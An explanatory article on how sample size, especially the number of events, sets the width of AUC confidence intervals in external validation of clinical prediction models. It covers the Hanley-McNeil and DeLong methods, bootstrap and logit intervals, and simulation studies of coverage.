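# Confidence intervals and small external test sets in clinical machine-learning papers

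## What an external test of a clinical model measures

A clinical prediction model is a rule, now usually a piece of software, that uses information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, scans and laboratory results, to estimate the risk that the patient has a certain disease or will have a certain event later. Older models are regression equations, which add up weighted patient characteristics. Newer ones use machine-learning methods such as random forests and neural networks, which can fit more complicated relations between characteristics and outcome. Researchers publish many models, but very few reach routine practice. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024), the first article in a *BMJ* series, cites more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19.

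An external test measures how well a clinical model works for patients other than the ones it learned from. Researchers often test the model at a second hospital and summarize the result in a single figure, the AUC. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, judge many of these tests too small to give reliable answers. How far the AUC can be generalized depends on the number of patients tested and on how well the second hospital represents others.

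### Development, internal testing and external validation

Researchers build a model on a development dataset of patients whose characteristics and outcomes they already know. The model's performance on those same patients, called its apparent performance, is usually too good because a flexible model overfits, meaning it fits accidents of the sample along with the real pattern. Collins and colleagues showed how large this effect can be with data from CRASH-2, a trial in 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly took subsets of the trial and built a model to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on the whole trial scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models built on small subsets scored from 0.7 to nearly 1 on their own data, and on average their scores were far too high.

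Internal validation can detect overfitting. Researchers either hold back some patients from the same source as an internal test set, or reuse the development data by resampling, for instance by fitting the model on nine tenths of the patients, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until each tenth has been used for testing. Neither method shows what happens when the patients, the equipment or the record-keeping change, because the test patients come from the same source as the rest. For this reason, Collins and colleagues object to calling a randomly held-back set "independent".

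External validation tests a finished model on patients from a different place, period or population than the patients used to develop it. Researchers apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting, and compare its predictions with the patients' actual outcomes (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*). The new patients may come from the same hospital in a later year (temporal validation) or from another hospital (geographical validation).

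Some of these tests are much harder than others. If the new patients closely resemble those used to develop the model, a good result shows little more than that the performance is reproducible. If a model from a specialist centre still performs well in general practice, that is evidence that it is transportable. Riley and colleagues repeat the advice that researchers should report how closely the two populations resemble each other, so that readers can tell whether a test assesses reproducibility or transportability.

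### The AUC as a count of pairs

AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the c statistic. The curve plots the share of sick patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Prediction researchers call the first patient an event and the second a non-event.

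The AUC of a small test set is easy to work out by hand. For example, a model might give risks of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30 to three patients who had the event, and 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to four who did not. Each pairing of a patient who had the event with one who did not scores 1 if the patient who had the event has the higher risk, 0 if the lower, and ½ if the risks are tied.

| | Non-event 0.60 | Non-event 0.40 | Non-event 0.20 | Non-event 0.10 |
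|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Event 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Event 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model ranks nine of the twelve pairs correctly, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. If the third event had been a different patient, with a predicted risk of 0.70, the bottom row would be four ones and the same model's AUC would be 11/12, or 0.92. The twelve pairs provide less evidence than twelve independent comparisons would, because they come from only seven patients. Each patient appears in several pairs, so one unusual patient can change a whole row or column. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the uncertainty of an AUC accounts for this dependence between pairs.

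An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every patient who had the event above every patient who did not. What counts as a good AUC varies by field. Riley and colleagues write that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, while 0.6 might be high where prediction is harder.

### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer.

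Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. A common summary is the calibration slope, whose ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

Poor calibration changes who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk that earlier researchers had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

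A threshold like that 20% also raises the question of whether acting on the model does more good than harm. For ADNEX, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. A measure called net benefit accounts for this trade-off. It is the number of true positives per patient tested minus the number of false positives per patient tested, with each false positive weighted by one ninth at a 10% threshold. Researchers compare the model's net benefit with that of treating everybody and of treating nobody. The AUC includes neither a threshold nor this trade-off, so under the 2024 guidance there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

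A miscalibrated model can still be useful, though. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found an AUC of 0.81 but a calibration slope of only 0.72. The model overestimated risks above 0.2. Its calibration was very good between 0.05 and 0.1, where they thought treatment decisions would be made, so it might still have been useful. The AUC alone would not have shown the overestimation or where it occurred.

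### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage and width

The patients in a test set are a sample of those who could have been in it. A model's true AUC at a hospital is the AUC it would have over an endless stream of patients like those the hospital treats, and the AUC on any particular hundred of them will be somewhat above or below that. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. Researchers have only one sample, so they estimate the standard error from it, either with a formula or by bootstrapping, which means redrawing patients from the test set with replacement many times and recomputing the AUC each time.

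A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method meant to capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples from the same population. The percentage it actually captures is called its coverage, which can differ from 95%. The interval's width is its upper limit minus its lower limit. For many methods the interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the width is about 3.92 standard errors. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93. The width is 0.04, which implies a standard error of about 0.01.

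The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the probability, before anyone has seen the data, that the procedure will produce an interval containing the true AUC. The true AUC is a fixed number, so a printed interval of 0.89 to 0.93 either contains it or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists reading such an interval as a 95% probability that the true AUC lies within it among the common misinterpretations. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey and colleagues) calls the inference from the procedure's 95% to a 95% probability for a particular interval the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy".

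Suppose ten large studies in similar hospitals have put a model's AUC at about 0.75, and an eleventh, small study reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.96. The study's method may well have 95% coverage, but a sensible reader will suspect that this interval is one of the misses, and will put the chance that it contains the true AUC below 95%. Turning an interval into a probability about the true value requires a starting judgement about which values are plausible. Bayesian statisticians supply this judgement, which is not part of an ordinary confidence interval.

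People very often misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made no real difference. Some researchers defend reading a 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value, but this reading does not follow from the standard theory.

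It is safer to read a confidence interval as the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, provided the method's assumptions hold. The width then matters most, because an interval from 0.65 to 0.95 would be consistent with either a weak model or an excellent one, whatever the point estimate.

### Which patients, and which hospital

The most important phrase in the definition for external validation is "the same population". When all the external patients come from one hospital, the population is that hospital's patients, and the interval describes how the AUC might have differed if other patients from there had been tested. Even this assumes that the tested patients resemble a random sample of the hospital's patients. Some papers are careful about this scope, such as *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026), whose appendix describes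 its bootstrap intervals as reflecting "patient-sampling variability in the test cohort". Most readers, however, want to know how the model would perform at a hospital that was not in the test.

A model's true AUC varies between hospitals because hospitals differ. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. Malignant tumours were found in 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres and 10% at the other centres. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. Case mix, the spread of patient characteristics and risks, affects AUC because similar patients are hard to rank.

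A model's performance can also depend on a hospital's equipment and routines. A neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on a random internal test set. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance. This suggests that the network had relied heavily on clues that may not exist at another hospital.

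So an external AUC from one hospital has two sources of uncertainty on top of each other:

observed AUC = average true AUC across hospitals + this hospital's departure from the average + sampling error

The standard error gives the typical size of the last term, the sampling error. The between-setting standard deviation, tau, gives the typical size of the middle term, the hospital's departure from the average. Testing more patients from the same hospital shrinks the sampling error towards zero but doesn't change the hospital's departure. A test on 100,000 patients from one hospital could therefore have an extremely narrow confidence interval and still be a poor guide to the model's performance at a nearby hospital. Estimating tau requires several external hospitals. The variation can be considerable. For one covid-19 mortality model tested in 24 cohorts, the AUC to expect in a new cohort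 ranged from 0.63 to 0.87.

A third source of uncertainty is which patients happened to be in the development data. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose adding it to the interval, because a different development sample would have produced a different model. This uncertainty matters when judging how solid the evidence behind a model is, but not when estimating how one finished model, with its equation or network weights fixed, performs on new patients.

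### A running example

Suppose researchers develop a model at one hospital and test it on 1,000 held-back patients from that hospital, 200 of whom have the outcome. The AUC is 0.88. They then test it on 100 patients from a second hospital, 20 of whom have the outcome, and the AUC is 0.85. They conclude that the model kept its performance in an external population and therefore generalises.

The review *Prediction models for progression from diabetic kidney disease to end-stage renal disease* interprets similar pooled AUCs in training and validation as a sign that the models kept similar discrimination in independent data, though it warns that the validation studies were few and at high risk of bias. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe how papers declare a model "validated" if the confidence interval for the external AUC includes the original AUC, or if the external AUC exceeds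 a target such as 0.7 or 0.8. They find no scientific basis for either rule.

The conclusion of the invented paper is about the model's true AUC at the second hospital and how it compares with the AUC at the first. To say that the model "generalises" is also to predict how it will perform at hospitals where nobody has tested it.

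## How the number of events sets the width of an AUC interval

In the running example, the claim that the model generalises rests on an external AUC of 0.85, measured on 20 patients who had the outcome and 80 who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.96, and it is this wide mainly because there are only 20 events.

### The Hanley-McNeil formula

The external test compares each of the 20 events with each of the 80 non-events, which makes 1,600 pairs. If the 1,600 comparisons were independent, like coin tosses, the variance of the AUC (the square of its standard error) would be 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,600, and the standard error would be only 0.009. But each event appears in 80 pairs and each non-event in 20, so the formula by Hanley and McNeil adds terms for the overlap:

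SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

- SE is the standard error and A is the AUC.
- n₁ is the number of events and n₀ the number of non-events.
- Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen events both score higher than one randomly chosen non-event.
- Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen event scores higher than two randomly chosen non-events.

If two pairs were independent, the model would rank both correctly with probability A². When the two pairs share a non-event, the probability is Q₁, which is higher because a non-event with a very low score is likely to rank below both events. The difference Q₁ − A² measures how strongly two such pairs tend to be ranked correctly or incorrectly together. Q₂ − A² does the same for pairs that share an event.

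Researchers can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the patients' scores. Hanley and McNeil also gave a shortcut, which assumes that the scores in each group follow a negative exponential distribution. Then Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), so the formula needs only the AUC and the two counts. For the external test, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. The top of the fraction is

0.1275 + 19 × 0.0166 + 79 × 0.0586 = 5.07

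Dividing by 1,600 gives a variance of 0.00317 and a standard error of 0.056. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.96. The 1,600 pairs give about the same precision as 40 independent pairs would.

Hanley and McNeil tried to show that the exponential assumption, though it looks arbitrary, has little effect on the standard error. In one example, a single reader had rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale. The standard error was 0.032 when calculated from the ratings without any assumption about distributions, 0.031 with the exponential shortcut, and 0.030 from a computer-fitted model. They also found that normal and gamma distributions gave much the same standard errors as the exponential one.

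In *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, Cortes and Mohri object that real scores may not follow any of these distributions. They cite a bound for any continuous distribution of scores, under which the variance can't exceed A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller group. For the external test, this allows a standard error of up to 0.080 and an interval from 0.69 to 1. They consider the bound too loose for practical use.

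*powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) uses a formula by Newcombe that replaces both n₁ and n₀ in the numerator with half the total number of patients. This formula gives a standard error of 0.049 and an interval from 0.75 to 0.95. With 20 events, the choice of formula matters somewhat, but none of these formulas gives a narrow interval.

### Why the smaller group dominates

Unless the groups are tiny, the Hanley-McNeil formula is close to a simpler one:

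SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/n₁ + (Q₁ − A²)/n₀

Each group adds its variance divided by its size, so a small group adds a lot. In the external test the events contribute about 0.0029 and the non-events about 0.0002, so collecting more non-events barely reduces the standard error. With 20 events, it would fall from 0.056 to 0.054 with 800 non-events, and would still be 0.054 with 10,000 patients in total. A paper that reports "10,000 external patients" without the number of events leaves out the figure that matters most for the width of the AUC interval.

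For a given number of patients, the interval is narrowest, or nearly so, when half of them had the outcome. If 50 of the 100 external patients had the outcome, the standard error would be 0.039 and the interval would run from 0.77 to 0.93.

Events dominate this calculation partly because of the exponential assumption, under which their scores are more spread out than those of non-events. If the external test had 80 events and 20 non-events, the shortcut would give a standard error of 0.040, while Newcombe's version would give 0.049 whichever group had 20. The general point holds without the assumption, because the upper bound that Cortes and Mohri cite depends only on the smaller group, which in most clinical tests is the group with the outcome.

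### Four times the patients for half the width

The internal test has ten times as many patients in each group as the external test, with 200 events and 800 non-events. Its AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of 0.016 and an interval from 0.85 to 0.91. If the external test had been as large, its AUC of 0.85 would have had an interval from 0.82 to 0.88.

The table gives the width of the 95% interval, from the Hanley-McNeil shortcut, when one patient in five has the outcome.

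| Events / non-events | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.85 | AUC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 40 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 50 / 200 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 / 400 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 200 / 800 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 400 / 1,600 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The standard error of an AUC shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the interval's width takes about four times as many, for example 200 events instead of 50. Reducing the width of the external interval from 0.22 to 0.11 would take 80 events and 320 non-events.

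AUC intervals are similarly wide for real models. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets from the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 image-classification tasks. The typical AUC interval was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 test cases.

### The DeLong method

The shortcut is useful to readers, who usually have only the AUC and the counts. Researchers who have every patient's score mostly use a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) introduced in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. They devised it to compare models, but it also gives the standard error of a single AUC, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. The widely used software package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) uses it by default for AUC intervals.

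The method goes as follows.

1. For each event, find the share of non-events that it outscores, counting a tie as half.
2. For each non-event, find the share of events that outscore it, again counting a tie as half.
3. Calculate the variance of the shares among the events, and divide it by the number of events.
4. Calculate the variance of the shares among the non-events, and divide it by the number of non-events.
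5. Add the two results and take the square root.

In symbols, with V for a patient's share:

SE² = Σ(V − A)² / [n₁(n₁ − 1)] over the events + Σ(V − A)² / [n₀(n₀ − 1)] over the non-events

In the earlier worked example of seven patients, the AUC was 0.75. The three events outscored 4, 3 and 2 of the four non-events, so their shares are 1, 0.75 and 0.50. The variance of these shares is 0.0625, and dividing by 3 gives 0.021. The shares of events that outscored each non-event are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. Their variance is 0.102, and dividing by 4 gives 0.025. Both sets of shares average 0.75, which is the AUC. The two results add up to 0.046, and the square root of that sum is the standard error, 0.215.

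The method has the same structure as the simplified Hanley-McNeil formula. If the model ranks each event above about the same share of non-events, the AUC depends little on which events are in the sample. If it ranks some events above nearly all non-events and others above hardly any, the AUC depends heavily on the mix of events, and only a larger number of events can reduce that variation.

The two methods usually agree. *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance* (Cleves, 2002) found little difference between them for continuous scores with more than 30 patients per group. For scores with only a few possible values, such as a four-point rating, the Hanley-McNeil standard errors tended to be too large.

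### Keeping the limits between 0 and 1

For the seven patients, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.33 to 1.17, although no AUC can exceed 1. The upper limit is also too high in the table's top row, where it is 1.03 for an AUC of 0.90 with 10 events.

Cutting the interval off at 1 leaves the rest of it symmetric around the estimate, which is a poor fit when the true AUC is high. Estimates from repeated samples are then skewed towards 0.5, because they have more room to fall below the true value than above it. Hanley and McNeil saw this skew in their simulations. For the CT scans, the symmetric interval ran from 0.845 to 0.965, while an exact method for proportions gave 0.824 to 0.951. They advised using the exact method when the number of misranked pairs, expressed in independent pairs, falls below about five. The external test in the running example has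 the equivalent of 40 independent pairs, of which 15%, or six, are misranked, so the symmetric interval is only just acceptable by this rule.

The usual remedy is the logit transformation, which stretches the scale from 0 to 1 into one without ends:

logit(A) = ln[A/(1 − A)]

The researchers calculate the interval on the logit scale, where the standard error becomes SE/[A(1 − A)], and then convert the limits back to the AUC scale, which keeps them between 0 and 1. For the seven patients, the interval becomes 0.24 to 0.97.

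For the external test, the logit of 0.85 is 1.73 and its standard error is 0.44. The limits on the logit scale are 0.87 and 2.60, which convert back to 0.70 and 0.93. This interval is about as wide as the ordinary one, 0.74 to 0.96, but lies lower. With 200 events, the logit interval is 0.81 to 0.88, almost the same as the ordinary one. If a small test reports a symmetric interval around a high AUC, the lower limit is probably somewhat too high.

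### When the number of events is itself random

The Hanley-McNeil and DeLong formulas treat the numbers of events and non-events as fixed, but researchers often fix only the total number of patients. If 20% of a hospital's patients have the outcome, a sample of 100 will contain 20 events on average, but 14 or 26 would not be surprising.

Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, derived an interval that accounts for this. They treat the numbers of correctly ranked pairs, events and non-events as three quantities that vary from sample to sample, and calculate the variance of the AUC from how these vary together. With 2,000 test patients, their intervals and DeLong's had the same average width, 0.043. With 20 test patients, theirs were much narrower, 0.29 against 0.49, but missed the true AUC much more often.

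The narrower intervals in small samples probably come from a variance estimate that is too low. A model's expected AUC is the same whether a sample contains 14 events or 26, so the random count changes the precision of the estimate but does not bias it. Averaged over the possible counts, the variance in the running example would be about 4% larger than with exactly 20 events, so allowing for the random count should make an interval very slightly wider, not narrower.

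The number of events is known once the test is finished, so the ordinary formulas can use it. Randomness in that number matters more during planning, because researchers who plan on 20 events may get fewer or more. At an AUC of 0.85, the interval would be 0.26 wide with 14 events and 0.20 wide with 26.

### The bootstrap

Bootstrapping replaces the formulas with brute force. In the running example it would work like this.

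1. Draw 20 events at random from the 20 events in the test set, with replacement, so that some patients appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 80 non-events from the 80 non-events in the same way.
3. Calculate the AUC of the resampled patients.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. Turn the resulting collection of AUCs into a lower and an upper limit.

Drawing events and non-events separately is called stratified resampling, and it is the default in the software by Robin and colleagues. The alternative is to draw 100 patients with replacement from all 100, which lets the number of events vary between resamples, as it would in a new sample. This is closer to how researchers usually recruit patients, but when events are very rare, some resamples may contain none and so have no AUC. With 3 events among 100 patients, this would happen in about one resample in 20.

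The number of resamples affects only the random noise in the bootstrap. In Robin and colleagues' experience, 2,000 resamples give a good estimate of only the first significant digit of a limit, while 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second. André and colleagues used 9,999, the default in the Python library SciPy. With that number, the required percentiles fall exactly on resampled values. The extra resamples add little computing time, since a bootstrap interval for a test set of this size takes seconds.

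Two of the three common ways to turn the resampled AUCs into limits are the percentile and basic methods. The **percentile** method takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The **basic** method reflects those percentiles around the observed AUC. If the percentiles were 0.73 and 0.94 and the observed AUC was 0.85, the basic limits would be 2 × 0.85 − 0.94 = 0.76 and 2 × 0.85 − 0.73 = 0.97. The reasoning is that if the resampled AUCs tend to fall below the observed one, the observed one probably tends to fall below the true one. For an AUC near 1, the reflection moves the interval up, which is usually the wrong direction, and can produce limits above 1.

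The **BCa** method (bias-corrected and accelerated) also uses percentiles, but different ones. It calculates them as

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / [1 − a(z₀ + z)] )

where z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper one, and Φ converts a standard normal value into a probability. The bias constant z₀ depends on the share of resampled AUCs at or below the observed AUC, and it is 0 if that share is exactly half. The acceleration a measures how lopsided the changes in the AUC are when the researchers leave out each patient in turn. If 46% of the resampled AUCs were at or below the observed one, z₀ would be −0.10. With an acceleration of −0.03, the method would take the 1.1th and 95.2th percentiles, which moves the whole interval down. That is the same direction as the logit correction.

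SciPy's bootstrap function uses BCa by default. André and colleagues found that the percentile method was the most dependable across many performance measures and the basic method was generally the worst, but BCa did better for AUCs from small samples.

### What 20 events cannot show

None of these variants adds information to the test set, because a bootstrap resample contains only patients who were already in it. Suppose 5% of a hospital's events have an unusual form of the disease that the model always scores lowest. A sample of 20 events has a 36% chance of including none of these patients, and in that case none of 10,000 resamples will include them either. André and colleagues list class imbalance, which leaves few patients in the rarer group, among the problems that "no method can fix".

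This limitation is most obvious when the observed AUC is exactly 1. Every event and every non-event in the DeLong calculation then has a share of 1. The shares don't vary, so the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 1 to 1. The Hanley-McNeil formula also gives a standard error of 0. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because any resample of perfectly separated patients is also perfectly separated. The logit of 1 is infinite, and the acceleration in the BCa method becomes zero divided by zero.

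Kampf and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 648 electrocardiogram features to predict coronary artery disease, using a subsample of 100 examinations. The model's AUC on its own training data was 1, and all four methods they compared gave an interval from 1 to 1. On the test patients, the same model had an AUC of 0.378, worse than guessing. Overfitting explains the perfect training AUC, but these methods would give a zero-width interval for any perfectly separated sample, including an external one.

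An observed AUC of 1 on 20 events is compatible with a true AUC well below 1. If a model scored 14% of events below every non-event and the rest above every non-event, its true AUC would be 0.86, yet about 5% of samples of 20 events would still give an AUC of 1. An interval from 1 to 1 therefore reflects a failure of the method used to calculate it.

### Several images per patient

All these calculations assume that the patients in the test set are independent. Imaging studies often break this assumption because they take several images of each patient and calculate the AUC over images.

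Suppose the 100 external patients had four scans each. An image-level analysis would count 80 events and 320 non-events, and at an AUC of 0.85 the Hanley-McNeil interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.90, half the width of the patient-level interval. But if the model gave all four scans of a patient the same score, the extra scans would add no information, and the correct interval would still be 0.74 to 0.96. Real scans of one patient are similar but not identical, so the correct width is between these two and depends on how similar the scans are.

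Bootstrapping images has the same flaw, since it treats each image as if it came from a new patient. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which deals with repeated blood tests on pigs, warns that the ordinary bootstrap misses the desired coverage for repeated measurements. One solution is to resample patients and keep all of each drawn patient's images together, which preserves the similarity between them. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) does this with 2,000 resamples. Another solution is to combine the scores of each patient's images into one, for example by taking the highest, and then use the ordinary methods.

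*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) calculates its main AUCs with each mammographic view as a separate prediction and checks its bootstrap intervals against DeLong's. The DeLong formula treats the views as independent, so close agreement between the two methods would not show that the intervals are wide enough.

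## Simulation studies of how often the intervals contain the true AUC

All the methods for calculating an interval are designed to give 95% coverage, but most use approximations that work best in large samples. Nobody can tell from a single real test set whether its interval contains the true AUC, because the true AUC is unknown. Statisticians therefore test the methods on simulated patients, for whom they set the true AUC.

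The usual design goes as follows.

1. Choose a distribution of scores for events and another for non-events. Together they fix the true AUC. For example, two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1.47 apart give a true AUC of 0.85.
2. Draw a test set of the chosen size at random from these distributions.
3. Calculate an interval from that test set with each method.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then count the share of each method's intervals that contain the true AUC and average their widths.

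The share of simulated intervals that contain the true AUC also has sampling error. With 10,000 repetitions and a real coverage of 95%, the observed share will usually be within 0.4 percentage points of 95%. A result of 94.8% is therefore consistent with 95% coverage, while 89% is a sign that the intervals miss the true AUC too often.

### Why symmetric intervals miss high AUCs

In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) simulated test sets of 40, 100 and 200 patients, half of whom had the event, with true AUCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They ran 10,000 repetitions for each combination. Coverage can jump between neighbouring values of the true AUC, so they also simulated values 0.01 higher and lower and averaged the three results.

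One of the methods was the Mann-Whitney interval, the estimated AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its coverage was about 95% only with 200 patients and a true AUC of 0.7. With 40 patients and a true AUC of 0.9, it was 89%. Kampf and colleagues later proved that this interval is identical to the ordinary DeLong interval, so the 89% also applies to the DeLong interval that much standard software prints by default.

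The main reason is that the standard error depends on the estimate, so an AUC estimated too high also gets a standard error that is too small. Suppose the true AUC is 0.9, and two research groups each test the model on 20 events and 20 non-events. By chance, one observes an AUC of 0.97 and the other 0.83. By the Hanley-McNeil shortcut, the first group's standard error is 0.028 and its interval runs from 0.91 to 1.03, which misses the true value. The second group's standard error is 0.066 and its interval runs from 0.70 to 0.96, which contains it. Both estimates are off by 0.07, but the higher one has an interval less than half as wide. Symmetric intervals that miss a high AUC therefore tend to lie above it.

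On the logit scale, the lucky group's interval would be 0.83 to 1.00, which contains the true AUC. In simulations by Kottas and colleagues, logit intervals contained the true AUC about 95% of the time with 100 or 200 patients, whatever the true AUC was, and up to 96% of the time with 40.

In small samples, the standard errors are also too low on average. Cleves simulated 100 combinations of sample size, overlap between the groups and spread of the scores, with 5,000 repetitions each, and compared the average estimated standard error with the actual spread of the 5,000 AUCs. With 25 or more patients per group, the estimated and actual values were close for continuous scores. With 10 per group, the DeLong, Hanley-McNeil and Bamber formulas all tended to give standard errors that were too low, especially when the model separated the groups well.

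Kampf and colleagues simulated test sets as small as 20 patients, 10 of whom had the event. Most external test sets are larger, but some subgroups are that small. For a true AUC of 0.92, the table gives each method's coverage, followed by the average width of its intervals.

| Method | 20 patients | 200 patients | 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong, symmetric | 79%, 0.22 | 94%, 0.07 | 95%, 0.02 |
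| Modified Wald | 86%, 0.25 | 97%, 0.09 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Kampf and colleagues' new interval | 0.4%, 0.01 | 88%, 0.06 | 95%, 0.02 |

The new interval was by far the narrowest with 20 patients, and it almost never contained the true AUC. Its logit version contained the true AUC in none of the 10,000 repetitions. The logit transformation corrects the shape of an interval, but it doesn't correct a variance estimate that is far too small.

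### Alternatives to the symmetric interval

The logit interval has done well in several comparisons. Kottas and colleagues report that Qin and Hotilovac compared nine intervals in 2008, favoured the logit interval and one based on empirical likelihood, and advised against the untransformed Mann-Whitney interval. According to Kampf and colleagues, Qin and Hotilovac also compared the Mann-Whitney interval with DeLong's, unaware that the two were the same.

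Like the DeLong method, empirical likelihood starts from the share of non-events that each event outscores. The average of these shares is the AUC. To check whether another AUC, such as 0.80, is plausible, the method reweights the events until the weighted average is 0.80. The interval includes 0.80 only if the weights needed are close to equal.

Qin and Zhou (2005), in *Empirical Likelihood Inference for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, tested the empirical likelihood interval with true AUCs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 and normal, log-normal and exponential scores. Its coverage was about as good as the logit interval's and always better than the symmetric interval's, most clearly at high AUCs. Qin and Zhou prefer it partly because the logit interval doesn't exist when the observed AUC is 1. This is rare at moderate sample sizes. In simulations by Kottas and colleagues, it happened in 14 of 10,000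 samples with 40 patients and a true AUC of 0.9, and in none of the other main scenarios.

Kottas and colleagues had a different aim, which was an interval that a reader could work out on a pocket calculator from a published AUC and the number of patients n. Their modified Wald interval is

AUC ± 1.96 × √[AUC × (1 − AUC) / (0.75n − 1)]

The formula uses the largest variance that the AUC could have under fairly mild conditions when the two groups are of equal size. For small studies, a continuity correction widens the interval by 1/(2n) on each side. With 40 patients, the corrected interval had about the same coverage as the logit interval but more statistical power, meaning a greater chance of excluding a reference value when the true AUC is above it. With a reference AUC of 0.8, the difference in power was as much as 17 percentage points. The logit interval gets its dependable coverage partly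 by extending further down, so a small study that uses it will less often show that a good model beats a minimum standard.

The choice of interval method hardly matters in larger samples. Kottas and colleagues reanalyzed a study of a blood marker for pancreatic cancer with 90 patients and 51 controls, where the AUC was 0.86. The logit interval was 0.79 to 0.91 and the symmetric one was 0.80 to 0.92. The lower limits from the other methods were all within 0.012 of the logit interval's lower limit.

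### Few events among many non-events

Most of these simulations used groups of equal size, while clinical test sets usually contain far more non-events than events. Kottas and colleagues therefore repeated their simulations with ratios of 1 to 2 and 1 to 9. The logit interval's median coverage was still 95% at 1 to 2 and slightly lower at 1 to 9. The modified Wald interval's median coverage was 93% at 1 to 2 and only 76% at 1 to 9.

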